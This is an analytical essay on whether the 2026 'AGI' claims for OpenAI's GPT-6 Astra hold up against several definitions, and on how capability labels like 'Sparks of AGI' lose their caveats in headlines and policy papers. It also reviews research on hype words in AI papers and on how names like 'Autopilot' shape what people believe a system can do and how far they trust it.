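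ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra's score of 62.7% there falls short of that. In its view, the higher score would not be enough to show that AGI had arrived, even if everyone accepted it. ARC Prize still called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the leading models can do.

### OpenAI's charter

The charter's test is whether a highly autonomous system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brockman's best evidence was computer use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he saw it as a possible start of the "AGI era", because a model that can operate ordinary software can in principle do almost any job done on a computer.

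The scores don't show that Astra does those jobs better than people. It scored 41.4% on office workflows, which suggests it doesn't outperform office workers unless people also do badly on the test. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, and it didn't publish a result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. When Artificial Analysis ran a benchmark weighted by economic value, Astra did worse than the model it replaced, which counts against a claim based on an economic definition.

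The definition is also open to interpretation. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Two people could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it does "most" valuable work. But on the evidence of September 2026, Astra would meet the definition only with a very generous choice of jobs.

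### Efficient learning

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra comes much closer to meeting this definition. With the adapter, it learned most of the games in fewer actions than a typical person, whereas ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people at this kind of learning.

The evidence still falls short of the definition's "any skill", because it covers only one family of small games. Astra also loses what it learns in a game when the session ends, whereas a person who learns to use a company's accounting system on Monday still knows it on Tuesday.

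How to measure efficiency is also disputed. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in a new game. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness would also count the training that came before. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. By Bach's measure, Astra is a very slow learner, even if it learns a new game quickly. Defenders of the model can reply that people also bring years of experience to a new game, although people have read far less than Astra.

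### The ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others require Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries. Success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

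Because the pass mark is eight, a system has to complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks, and nobody had shown that Astra could. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof. Astra put the proof into checkable form. That counts towards the task on proofs, but the task covers proofs in general, not just one. The AGI Society rightly concludes from this that abilities spread across several of a company's systems do not necessarily belong to the one it is selling.

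Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is fair, because hardly any human could do eight of them, which makes the list a strange test of human-level ability. But this is not enough to support the claim about Astra, because the results available in September did not settle whether it could do most of the easier tasks either.

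The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found no generally accepted test of AGI. Many of the proposed tests had not been tried on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

### Who accepted the label

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He considers the first large language models general because people could ask them to do almost anything, even though the models were barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

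This position is consistent, and it fits the literal meaning of "general" better than most. But it doesn't support Huang's claim. If AGI came with the early language models, it did not arrive in September 2026, and Astra is a much better example of something that already existed. A buyer would also learn very little from the label, since weak and strong systems can both qualify for it.

Forrester, a company that advises businesses on technology, accepted the AGI label for Astra itself. It had published its criteria in August 2025, so it cannot be accused of choosing a definition to suit the result. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. Forrester judged that Astra could build tools because it wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra could also learn,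 but only within a session. Collaboration was the weakest part of the case, because models do not yet adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

Forrester called the result "competent AGI", the first of four stages. It describes that stage as a system that works within a specific field under close supervision. That is nearly the opposite of its general definition of AGI, which requires autonomy across fields. Its detailed findings, for example that Astra can build tools but forgets what it has learned, are more useful to a manager making plans than the claim that "AGI is here".

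### Who rejected it

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his standard is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which a system could meet by taking over most paid work, even if it still failed at something a child finds easy.

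Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra and told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. He also found that it lacked a creative spark. His comparison covered only the tasks he had given Astra. A system that did all of an expert's work faster would meet many definitions of AGI.

Johnson rejected the claim on more fundamental grounds. She argued that AGI has no stable definition to check the claim against, and that high scores on particular tests cannot show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. Even if she is right, it follows only that nobody was in a position to say either that AGI had arrived or that Astra was not AGI.

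### What listeners would have expected

Information Age told its readers that AGI usually means a system as intelligent as humans, and most people who saw the headlines probably understood it in roughly that way. They would have expected Astra to do an ordinary office job without much help. The launch results do not support that expectation, so Huang's claim was inflated in the sense that the general public probably understood it.

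Brockman's claim is harder to judge, because he called it a personal view and let others decide. But his remarks fit the pattern of strategic polysemy. On the day his company had a product to launch, he offered a phrase with a dramatic everyday meaning to reporters who were sure to print it, and when they pressed him he fell back on a "spiritual concept". His closing line appeared in headlines, mostly without the hedges, so for readers who saw only the headline, the label was also inflated.

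Some of the mockery could lead people to underestimate Astra. Someone who concluded that it was all marketing would have missed the rise on ARC-AGI-3 and a mathematics score close to the maximum. A person can reject the AGI label and still think that September 2026 was an important month.

### How the word went away and came back

Huang and Brockman used a term that much of the industry had spent a year distancing itself from. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident" it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). That month, he also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). By August, he called it "not a super-useful term".

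Others followed, and Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collected several examples. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called the term AGI "outdated", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed any company's announcement of its own AGI as "benchmark hacking". "Superintelligence", which was no clearer and set a higher target, partly replaced the term. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Altman, in remarks reported by Windows Central, suggested that we might already have passed AGI and that superintelligence was the new term. He said that "we never defined" AGI, although OpenAI's charter had done so in 2018.

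Goldman attributes much of the retreat to GPT-5, which disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. The disappointment probably sped up the retreat but can't fully explain it, because Altman had complained about the term seven months earlier. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, suspected companies of trying to avoid regulation, but he offered no direct evidence. The term also used to have consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but by the time of the Astra briefing, Brockman could say that it no longer triggered anything there.

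Gizmodo's simpler explanation was that language models could not reach AGI and the companies were starting to notice. Astra's results make that explanation look much less likely. The companies' confidence had also begun to return before the launch. In the spring of 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI".

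The term "AGI" may have returned partly as an honest reaction to better models. But the definition in OpenAI's charter had not changed, and nobody announced that Astra had met it. The term faded around a disappointing release and came back with an impressive one, so its use reflected the companies' confidence more than their systems' capabilities.

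## How do labels travel from research papers to the press and government documents?

Most headlines about Astra left out Brockman's hedges. Something similar happened in 2023 to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", the Microsoft paper that called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Within seven months, journalists, campaigners and British officials had drawn on the paper, so we can compare how each treated the label and its qualifications.

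### The paper and its caveats

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues posted the 155-page paper as a preprint in March 2023, before any journal had reviewed it. They had spent months giving unusual tasks to an early version of GPT-4. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes several of them. When the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top. They also asked for a program that draws a unicorn and deleted the code for the horn, and GPT-4 repaired the drawing when asked. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

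These demonstrations are decent evidence of breadth, because few people are likely to have asked for such things before, but they are poor evidence of reliability. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told the Times that the behaviours "are not always consistent".

The researchers described GPT-4 as incomplete and only a first step. They also conceded in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation, as the computer scientist Maarten Sap pointed out to the Times. Outsiders could not check the results because the researchers had used a version without the later training that discourages hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

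The title conveys little of this, apart from the words "sparks" and, in the subtitle, "early experiments". Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told the Times that they had been unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" hoping it would excite their fellow researchers. Researchers rarely say so openly that they chose a capability label for its effect on an audience. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which made GPT-4.

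Sap called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought it showed "some interesting phenomena" and then made "really over-the-top claims". In the researchers' defence, nobody yet had good words for the system they were describing, and they did include caveats. But they put the bold claim in the title and left the caveats for the text, as Wei and colleagues had done the year before.

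### What the headlines kept

The label first changed within the month, when the American commentary site Hot Air replaced "artificial general intelligence" with "human intelligence" in the headline of its post *Latest ChatGPT showing "sparks" of human intelligence* (2023). The post itself still quoted the phrase "only a first step". The trade publication BigDATAwire was more careful. Its article *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) kept the label but turned the claim into a question, and reported that the researchers had used an unrestricted version of the model.

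The New York Times story reached a much larger audience in May. Its headline, preserved in AllSides' *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* (2023), attributes the claim to Microsoft and softens it with the word "signs". But "human reasoning" is a different claim from "sparks of AGI", because a system could be useful across many fields without reasoning as people do. In the article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said it was unclear whether GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning. The article also included Sap's criticism and the problem of checking the results.

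Eight days later, the Genetic Literacy Project, a science site, republished part of the story as *Microsoft claims that its AI has achieved human reasoning skills* (2023), changing "shows signs of" to "has achieved". The new wording overstated Microsoft's claim, but the full headline also included critics' view that the scientists were kidding themselves, which made readers more likely to doubt the claim.

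The most misleading change for ordinary users was probably in HotHardware's headline, *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*. The researchers had tested an early, unreleased version of GPT-4, while ChatGPT was a product anyone could try. A reader could easily have credited ChatGPT with the abilities of a system that Microsoft described as more powerful.

The Fox Business headline *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* kept the word "sparks" but replaced "AGI" with "human-level performance", which more readers would understand. It is reasonable for an editor to replace a technical term, but "AGI" is ambiguous, and the new phrase conveys only one of its stronger meanings.

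Bubeck, like journalists, dropped the hedges. On Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers*, he said that with GPT-4 it became clear to him that the model "really understood something", namely what a unicorn is, and that he had never expected to live to see what he would call "a real artificial intelligence". Reporters could have taken a stronger claim from the interview than from the paper's introduction.

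Three of these articles kept at least one important caveat in the text, but the headlines kept very little. Six headlines can show how a qualification gets lost, but estimating how often this happens would require collecting all the coverage of the paper, including accurate stories, and counting the outlets that ignored it.

### From "sparks" to "proto-AGI"

In *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence in GPT-4* (2023), the forum writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the researchers as "essentially saying" that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "a kind of early stage proto-AGI". This is fairly close to their wording and keeps the word "reasonably", but "proto-AGI" is a less plain warning than their word "incomplete". Mowshowitz also pointed out Microsoft's conflict of interest.

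The education newsletter about Astra then used "proto-AGI" in September 2026. Both this use and Mowshowitz's are commentary. The news stories described above used "human reasoning" or "human-level" instead, and British officials wrote about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These examples fit the impression that "proto-AGI" is common in forums and newsletters and rare in official documents, but they are too few to establish it, and there seems to be no published count of the term in papers, news and policy texts. The newsletter writer may well have picked up the word independently of Mowshowitz, so the two uses don't show that it spread from him to the newsletter.

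### What campaigners and later researchers made of it

The Future of Life Institute cited the paper almost at once in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter used it to support the statement that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". This turned informal observations of one unreleased model into a claim about contemporary systems in general and left out the researchers' warning about their method, though it did not repeat the "AGI" label. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern. Their complaint shows that researchers can lose control of how either side of the debate uses their findings.

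Later papers treated "Sparks" as the standard statement of a position. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says Bubeck and colleagues "explicitly" claimed that language models have a form of general intelligence, and that they "showed" GPT-4 could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The range of tasks is accurate, but "showed" is firmer than the researchers' description of their own method. The same passage presents François Chollet's argument, that a high score measures skill which developers can produce with enough training data, as a response to "Sparks". The objection still applies to the paper, but the passage gets the order of events wrong, because Chollet made the argument in 2019, four years before "Sparks" came out.

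Critics helped to spread the label too. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) described a "perfect storm" for seeing spurious "sparks" of AGI in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*. Their main target was a different paper, which went viral in 2023 with the claim that language models learn literal maps of the world. That paper's evidence came from a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers inside a model to see whether it can predict something else, here the coordinates of places.

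Altmeyer and colleagues showed how little such a result may mean by testing a small neural network that they had not trained. They fed it data about places, including distorted coordinates and many columns of random numbers. A probe fitted to the network's internal numbers still recovered a rough world map. Since an untrained network does not understand geography, a successful probe cannot by itself prove that a trained one does.

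Their argument counts against that inference but does not explain what Bubeck's team observed. The untrained network had received coordinates as input, whereas a language model has to extract any geography from text. A map recovered by a probe is also a different kind of evidence from a repaired drawing of a unicorn. By 2024 "sparks" had become shorthand for AGI claims in general, so a reader could mistake a refutation of one claim for a refutation of another.

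The map paper also shows how slowly corrections spread. A revised version toned down the claims after public criticism, but the first version had already gone viral on the social network X, where, according to Altmeyer and colleagues, most of the reaction was surprise and excitement.

### What British officials did with the label

Unlike the headline writers, UK officials used examples from "Sparks" without adopting its conclusion that GPT-4 was an early AGI. Their discussion paper *Frontier AI*, prepared before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, lists things that the leading models could do "with varying degrees of success and reliability". One item is combining ideas from very different fields, for which it cites "Sparks" and a paper from Google. A later footnote refers readers to "many putative examples" of general reasoning in "Sparks". *Frontier AI* also reproduces one of GPT-4's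 answers from "Sparks" to illustrate progress since GPT-2.

The annex, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), cites "Sparks" to support both the cautious statement that "some argue that current models display nascent capabilities" and the statement that models sometimes fail on very simple mathematics problems. None of the six headlines indicated that the paper contained evidence of weakness.

The annex also warned that many experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that companies needed to look powerful to attract investment. It concluded that concentrating on AGI "may not be productive", because a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it matches humans at every task.

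Labels do not always become more inflated at each step. Unlike a headline writer, the British authors consulted more than 50 experts for the annex, had months to write it, and could use a footnote to say exactly what a source supported. They may also have been unusually careful. Both documents state that they do not represent government policy, so they show how officials summarised the research, not what ministers took from it.

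AGI language also reaches governments without passing through a research paper. Gladstone AI, a company that studied AI risks for the US State Department, reported that executives and researchers at the top laboratories thought AGI plausible within five years. It attributed the forecast to these people, many of whom had a stake in the matter, rather than to any test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's own testers, started from measurements and said that the trend might plausibly lead in the coming years to capabilities "widely acknowledged as" AGI. This wording avoids defining AGI by leaving others to decide what counts.

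### Counting promotional words

Several teams have counted words in papers to find out whether AI researchers in general have become more boastful. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted how many "sensational" words appeared per 100 words of each abstract in papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. They used an existing list that groups the words by what they promote, such as importance, novelty or scale.

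The rate rose by about half, from 1.10 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. In a 200-word abstract, that is an increase from about two such words to between three and four. The rate rose more slowly in papers outside machine learning. The gap widened after 2022, when AI writing assistants became popular, and Rangarajan and Krishnan suggest that the assistants amplify hype. The timing is consistent with this, but the general excitement after ChatGPT could also have changed how people wrote.

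Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, did a similar but much larger count, covering about 17 million articles from 23 fields published between 2000 and 2024. They divided the number of hype words in each abstract by its length, using a list of 139 terms that includes "novel", "robust", "key", "first" and "efficient". Use of these terms rose in every field and accelerated from 2023. Computer science overtook business as the field that used them most. The results barely changed with a different list of words.

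They also scored each abstract for words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve". In the four scientific fields they compared, abstracts in the top quarter for these words had hype scores about 30% higher than those in the bottom quarter. Part of that difference may arise because the two word lists overlap. "Groundbreaking", for example, counts as both a sign of AI writing and a hype word. Even if the association is real, it could be because language models added the hype or because authors who like to promote their work are also keener to use them.

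These studies provide good evidence that the style of abstracts has changed, but much less evidence about false claims, partly because the same word can be promotional in one sentence and plain in the next. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) tested this on grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Three annotators read 550 sentences containing adjectives of novelty and judged, among other things, whether the adjective expressed a positive judgement and whether removing it would lose any information. The word "novel" in "discovered a novel gene" counts as hype because a discovery is new anyway, but "first" in "the first weeks of therapy" does not.

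The annotators initially disagreed on 119 sentences and discarded 13 after discussion. They judged 145 of the remaining 537 not to be hype. They always counted "groundbreaking" as hype, which was more or less the rule in their guidelines, but they counted "novel" as hype in only 36% of cases and "first" in 34%. A program that counts every "novel" as hype would be wrong about most of them, at least in medical grant applications. The trends could still be sound if the share of promotional uses has stayed the same over the years, but nobody has checked that for AI papers.

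The other difficulty is that an inflated capability claim may contain no promotional adjective. "A novel, robust and efficient method for sorting photographs" contains three words from Cunningham and colleagues' list and may be accurate, while "GPT-4 understands what a unicorn is" contains none and is a far bigger claim. Batalo and colleagues distinguish hype, which they treat as a matter of value judgements, from exaggeration, which changes the strength of a claim, for instance from "might cause cancer" to "causes cancer". Inflated capability labels mostly exaggerate, through nouns and verbs that the word lists leave out.

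### Comparing claims with evidence

A better measure would compare each claim with the results behind it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this within a single paper. The researchers collected 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another large AI conference. Eight language models picked out 10,641 sentences in the abstracts and introductions that stated the paper's own claims, then searched the body of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures.

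The models scored each claim for overstatement from 0 (the evidence fully supports it) to 1 (it clearly goes beyond the evidence). They did this once using only the paper and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. Adding a review raised the score slightly, by 0.028 on average.

A claim can score high without a word like "groundbreaking". In one example, the researchers rewrote a claim from a published paper at several strengths without changing the evidence. A model they had trained on the scores gave 0.85 to a version saying that the authors "formally prove" an effect, since the paper contained experiments but no such proof. It gave 0.1 to a version that began "our observations suggest" and described the effect as one of several.

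This is much closer to measuring inflation than a word count is, but the human check covered only 30 claims, rated by two evaluators. The agreement between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues also used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, which makes the data cleaner but less typical. They wanted to train and test a detector, so the scores shouldn't be used to estimate how common overstatement is in AI research or whether it is increasing.

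Even a perfect version would miss some inflated labels, because it checks a claim only against the paper's own evidence. If a benchmark is faulty, a claim that matches the score will look well supported. It could also miss strategic polysemy, because "our model reasons" could fit the evidence under a paper's narrow definition and still mislead a newspaper reader who has never seen that definition.

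### Press releases and newsrooms

The best measurements of how claims change between research papers and the press come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the article did, and 40% gave readers more direct advice than the article did. Causal claims were exaggerated in 81% of news stories when the release had exaggerated them, compared with 18% when it had not.

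Those figures suggest that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists is already in the press releases universities send them. They don't prove that the releases cause exaggerated news, because some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, in which they proposed changes to about 300 British press releases so that the wording matched the evidence. Headlines tended to be more accurate when the releases were. Randomly assigning releases to receive the proposed changes had only a small effect, partly because press offices did not always adopt them. The more careful releases got as much coverage as the others, which should reassure press officers who fear that caveats put reporters off.

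Other researchers have used computers to compare papers with press releases or news stories, but the projects that Batalo and colleagues list also concern health. Applying the percentages to AI would be a mistake. Health researchers broadly agree that a correlation alone doesn't justify the word "causes", so two people can usually agree on whether a press release went too far. AI researchers have no similar agreement on what evidence justifies moving from "solves these puzzles" to "reasons" to "AGI". AI companies also often announce a model without a journal article to compare the announcement with. In the case of "Sparks", the researchers chose the striking phrase themselves; a press officer didn't add it.

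Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, looked at 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and the balance may have changed since. It doesn't show that the company sources were wrong, and they may be the only people who know anything about an unreleased model. But a newsroom that depends on them will tend to adopt their vocabulary and will have fewer people to ask whether a label fits.

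For AI, researchers have measured the wording of abstracts and the choice of news sources, and they have begun to measure how well papers' claims match their results. The evidence that caveats are lost between a paper, a headline and an official report still comes from examples. A proper test would take a random sample of capability claims, including unremarkable ones, and record which qualifications remained in every press release, news story and government document that used the claims.

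## Do labels change what people believe a system can do?

Some headline writers turned "sparks of AGI" into "human reasoning", but nobody tested whether this changed what readers expected of GPT-4. Researchers have run other tests in which they described the same system to different people in different words and compared the reactions. They measured what people believed the system could do, how much they said they trusted it and, in a few cases, how they used it. A label can affect one of these without affecting the others.

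### Ten terms for one kind of system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten terms that researchers use for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, rated one term, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model". They received no other description of the software, so differences in ratings between the groups came from the terms.

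People rated a system as more competent when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "machine learning". They did this by saying how far they agreed with statements such as that the system has great potential. The choice of term explained 18% of the variation in these ratings, 14% in how human-like the system seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed. "Computer" and "computer program" also scored high on competence, so plain words did not always lower expectations.

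The same people then compared the system with a human on 13 specific tasks, including predicting the weather, evaluating X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The terms made no significant difference to these ratings, which varied much more by task. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while the gap between predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness was more than 1.8 points.

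Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led participants to treat every term as "not a human". With about 40 people per term, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, though even that would be small compared with the differences between tasks.

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues put six of the terms into short workplace stories. In one story the system assigns maintenance work to a factory employee, and in the other it evaluates his phone calls with customers. Each of 622 people read one story, which described the system with one of the terms or replaced it with a human manager. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Since "artificial intelligence" had sounded more competent than "algorithm" in the earlier experiment, a label can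 apparently raise expectations of ability and still lower trust.

The terms had no effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. No term always did best. "Sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust for evaluating phone calls and the least for assigning maintenance work.

### "Autopilot" and its rivals

Researchers have tested the effects of product names most directly in driver assistance. A "Level 2" system, in the car industry's standard classification, controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each heard two of five product names for Level 2 systems, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on. Every activity seemed safer under Tesla's name, "Autopilot", than under any of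 the other four.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed people about the names of five driver-assistance systems, without mentioning the car brands or describing the systems. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names: Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Six per cent thought it would be all right to take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

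This is good evidence that the name mattered, because respondents were randomly assigned a name and about 800 people answered for each one. But some of them probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's system and had read about it, so the survey measured the effect of the word together with its reputation. The same name might have a smaller effect if an unknown company used it.

The names also gave people a poor idea of how the systems differed. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Yet at most a third of people thought it was safe to let go of the wheel with Super Cruise. Almost half thought so with Autopilot, even though its manual called its steering a "hands-on feature". For hands-free driving, "Autopilot" was an inflated label and "Super Cruise"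 was, if anything, understated.

IIHS also mentions fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These crashes and California's later case against Tesla made the name notorious, but they do not show that the drivers let go of the wheel because of the name.

### A name and the training that came with it

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) is a road study that two researchers at the research company Westat did for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity linked to an American motoring organisation. The researchers taught 90 drivers to use Super Cruise under an invented name, which was "AutonoDrive" for half of them and "DriveAssist" for the other half. The drivers answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway with the system, and then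 answered many of the same questions again.

All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to pay attention to the road at all times, but the AutonoDrive group still expected more of the system. Before the drive, they were more confident on all eight questions about whether it would avoid a collision by itself, for instance with a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using it.

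The groups differed in more than the system's name. The AutonoDrive brochure showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head, while the driver in the DriveAssist brochure rested their hands near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video described the system's abilities energetically, then read its limitations quickly in a flat voice. Some drivers saw a live demonstration instead, in which the AutonoDrive demonstrator threw up his hands and personally vouched for the system's reliability.

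Both groups received the same basic safety information, all of it true. The study is therefore good evidence that emphasis can mislead people even when every statement is true, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the name. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

To separate the effects of name and training, a study would need at least four groups, pairing each name with each style of training. The foundation also lists Tefft (2022), *Driver expectations of a partial driving automation system in relation to branding*, which might do this, judging by its title. The journal article of the same title, by Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), used the same design with 90 drivers, so each name was still tied to its own style of training.

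A smaller German experiment has a similar problem. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 people the dashboard displays of seven systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", and the other saw advertising-style names, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot". The first group correctly identified their own role 73% of the time, compared with 50% in the second. But the first group's displays also carried reminders such as "Please supervise and correct", and more than half of that group said they had relied on these. They were no better than the second group at saying which activities, such as watching a film, a system allowed.

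### Descriptions that make a system sound human

Critics of words like "understand" and "decide" often assume that such language makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and 16 fictional products, arranged in pairs such as a restaurant recommender and a tool that suggests investments. For each pair, people saw one product, chosen at random, described in human-like language and the other in plainer language, and said which they would be more likely to trust.

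People chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%, which is not significantly different from half. The result was almost the same when people judged which product would work better for users in general. One of the researchers, Bender, has long criticised human-like language about AI, so it seems unlikely that the team was biased towards finding such language harmless.

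Some products were exceptions. People tended to prefer the human-like descriptions of recommenders and personal assistants, while in one round they preferred the plainer descriptions of surveillance drones. Words that credit a product with thought, such as "know" and "believe", had a small advantage when the researchers combined both rounds. But this advantage came entirely from the first round, in which those words described the recommenders and assistants. It disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of language for tutoring and shopping products. The kind of product therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of wording.

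Many participants explained their choices by the stakes. One trusted the restaurant recommender because a bad meal matters less than a bad investment. These differences in stakes could easily have hidden a modest effect of wording. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) separately analysed about 3,000 written explanations and found that the descriptions influenced some people's judgements. The experiment rules out a large general effect on trust, but it did not measure what people thought the products could do.

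In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 Americans without specialist knowledge either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

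People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.0, compared with about 4.5 in the other groups) and for emotional ones (about 2.2, compared with 1.6). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not significantly change beliefs about mental capacities.

Trust again followed a different pattern, with people who had watched the tool video trusting the models' answers more than those who had watched the companion video (4.8 versus 4.3). Evidently, people can attribute more of a mind to a system without trusting its answers more. A company that wants customers to rely on its product might therefore do better to call it a tool, and critics who worry about reliance may be focusing on the wrong labels.

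### What people do

Labels change what people say about a system more easily than how they use it. In the AAA study, the AutonoDrive group kept both hands off the wheel for 88% of the analysed time, compared with 77% in the DriveAssist group. They also kept their feet off the pedals for 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Both differences were statistically significant. But the car was designed to let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so this was a sign of confidence more than misuse.

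In the more worrying test, the system handed back control without warning, and the results suggest a danger but do not establish one. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's (2020) summary of the study, 23% of AutonoDrive drivers took five seconds or more to respond, compared with 6% of the other group. In the full report, however, Singer and Jenness tested whether drivers had responded within four seconds, a limit they had judged to be reasonably safe, and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.22, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance). The experimenter also told some slow drivers to take the wheel, which makes the longest times hard to interpret.

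Singer and Jenness also describe a 2018 German simulator experiment in which introductory material either encouraged or discouraged trust in a more advanced system. Drivers who read the encouraging version looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. This is stronger evidence that descriptions can affect safety, but this experiment also tested a whole introduction rather than a name.

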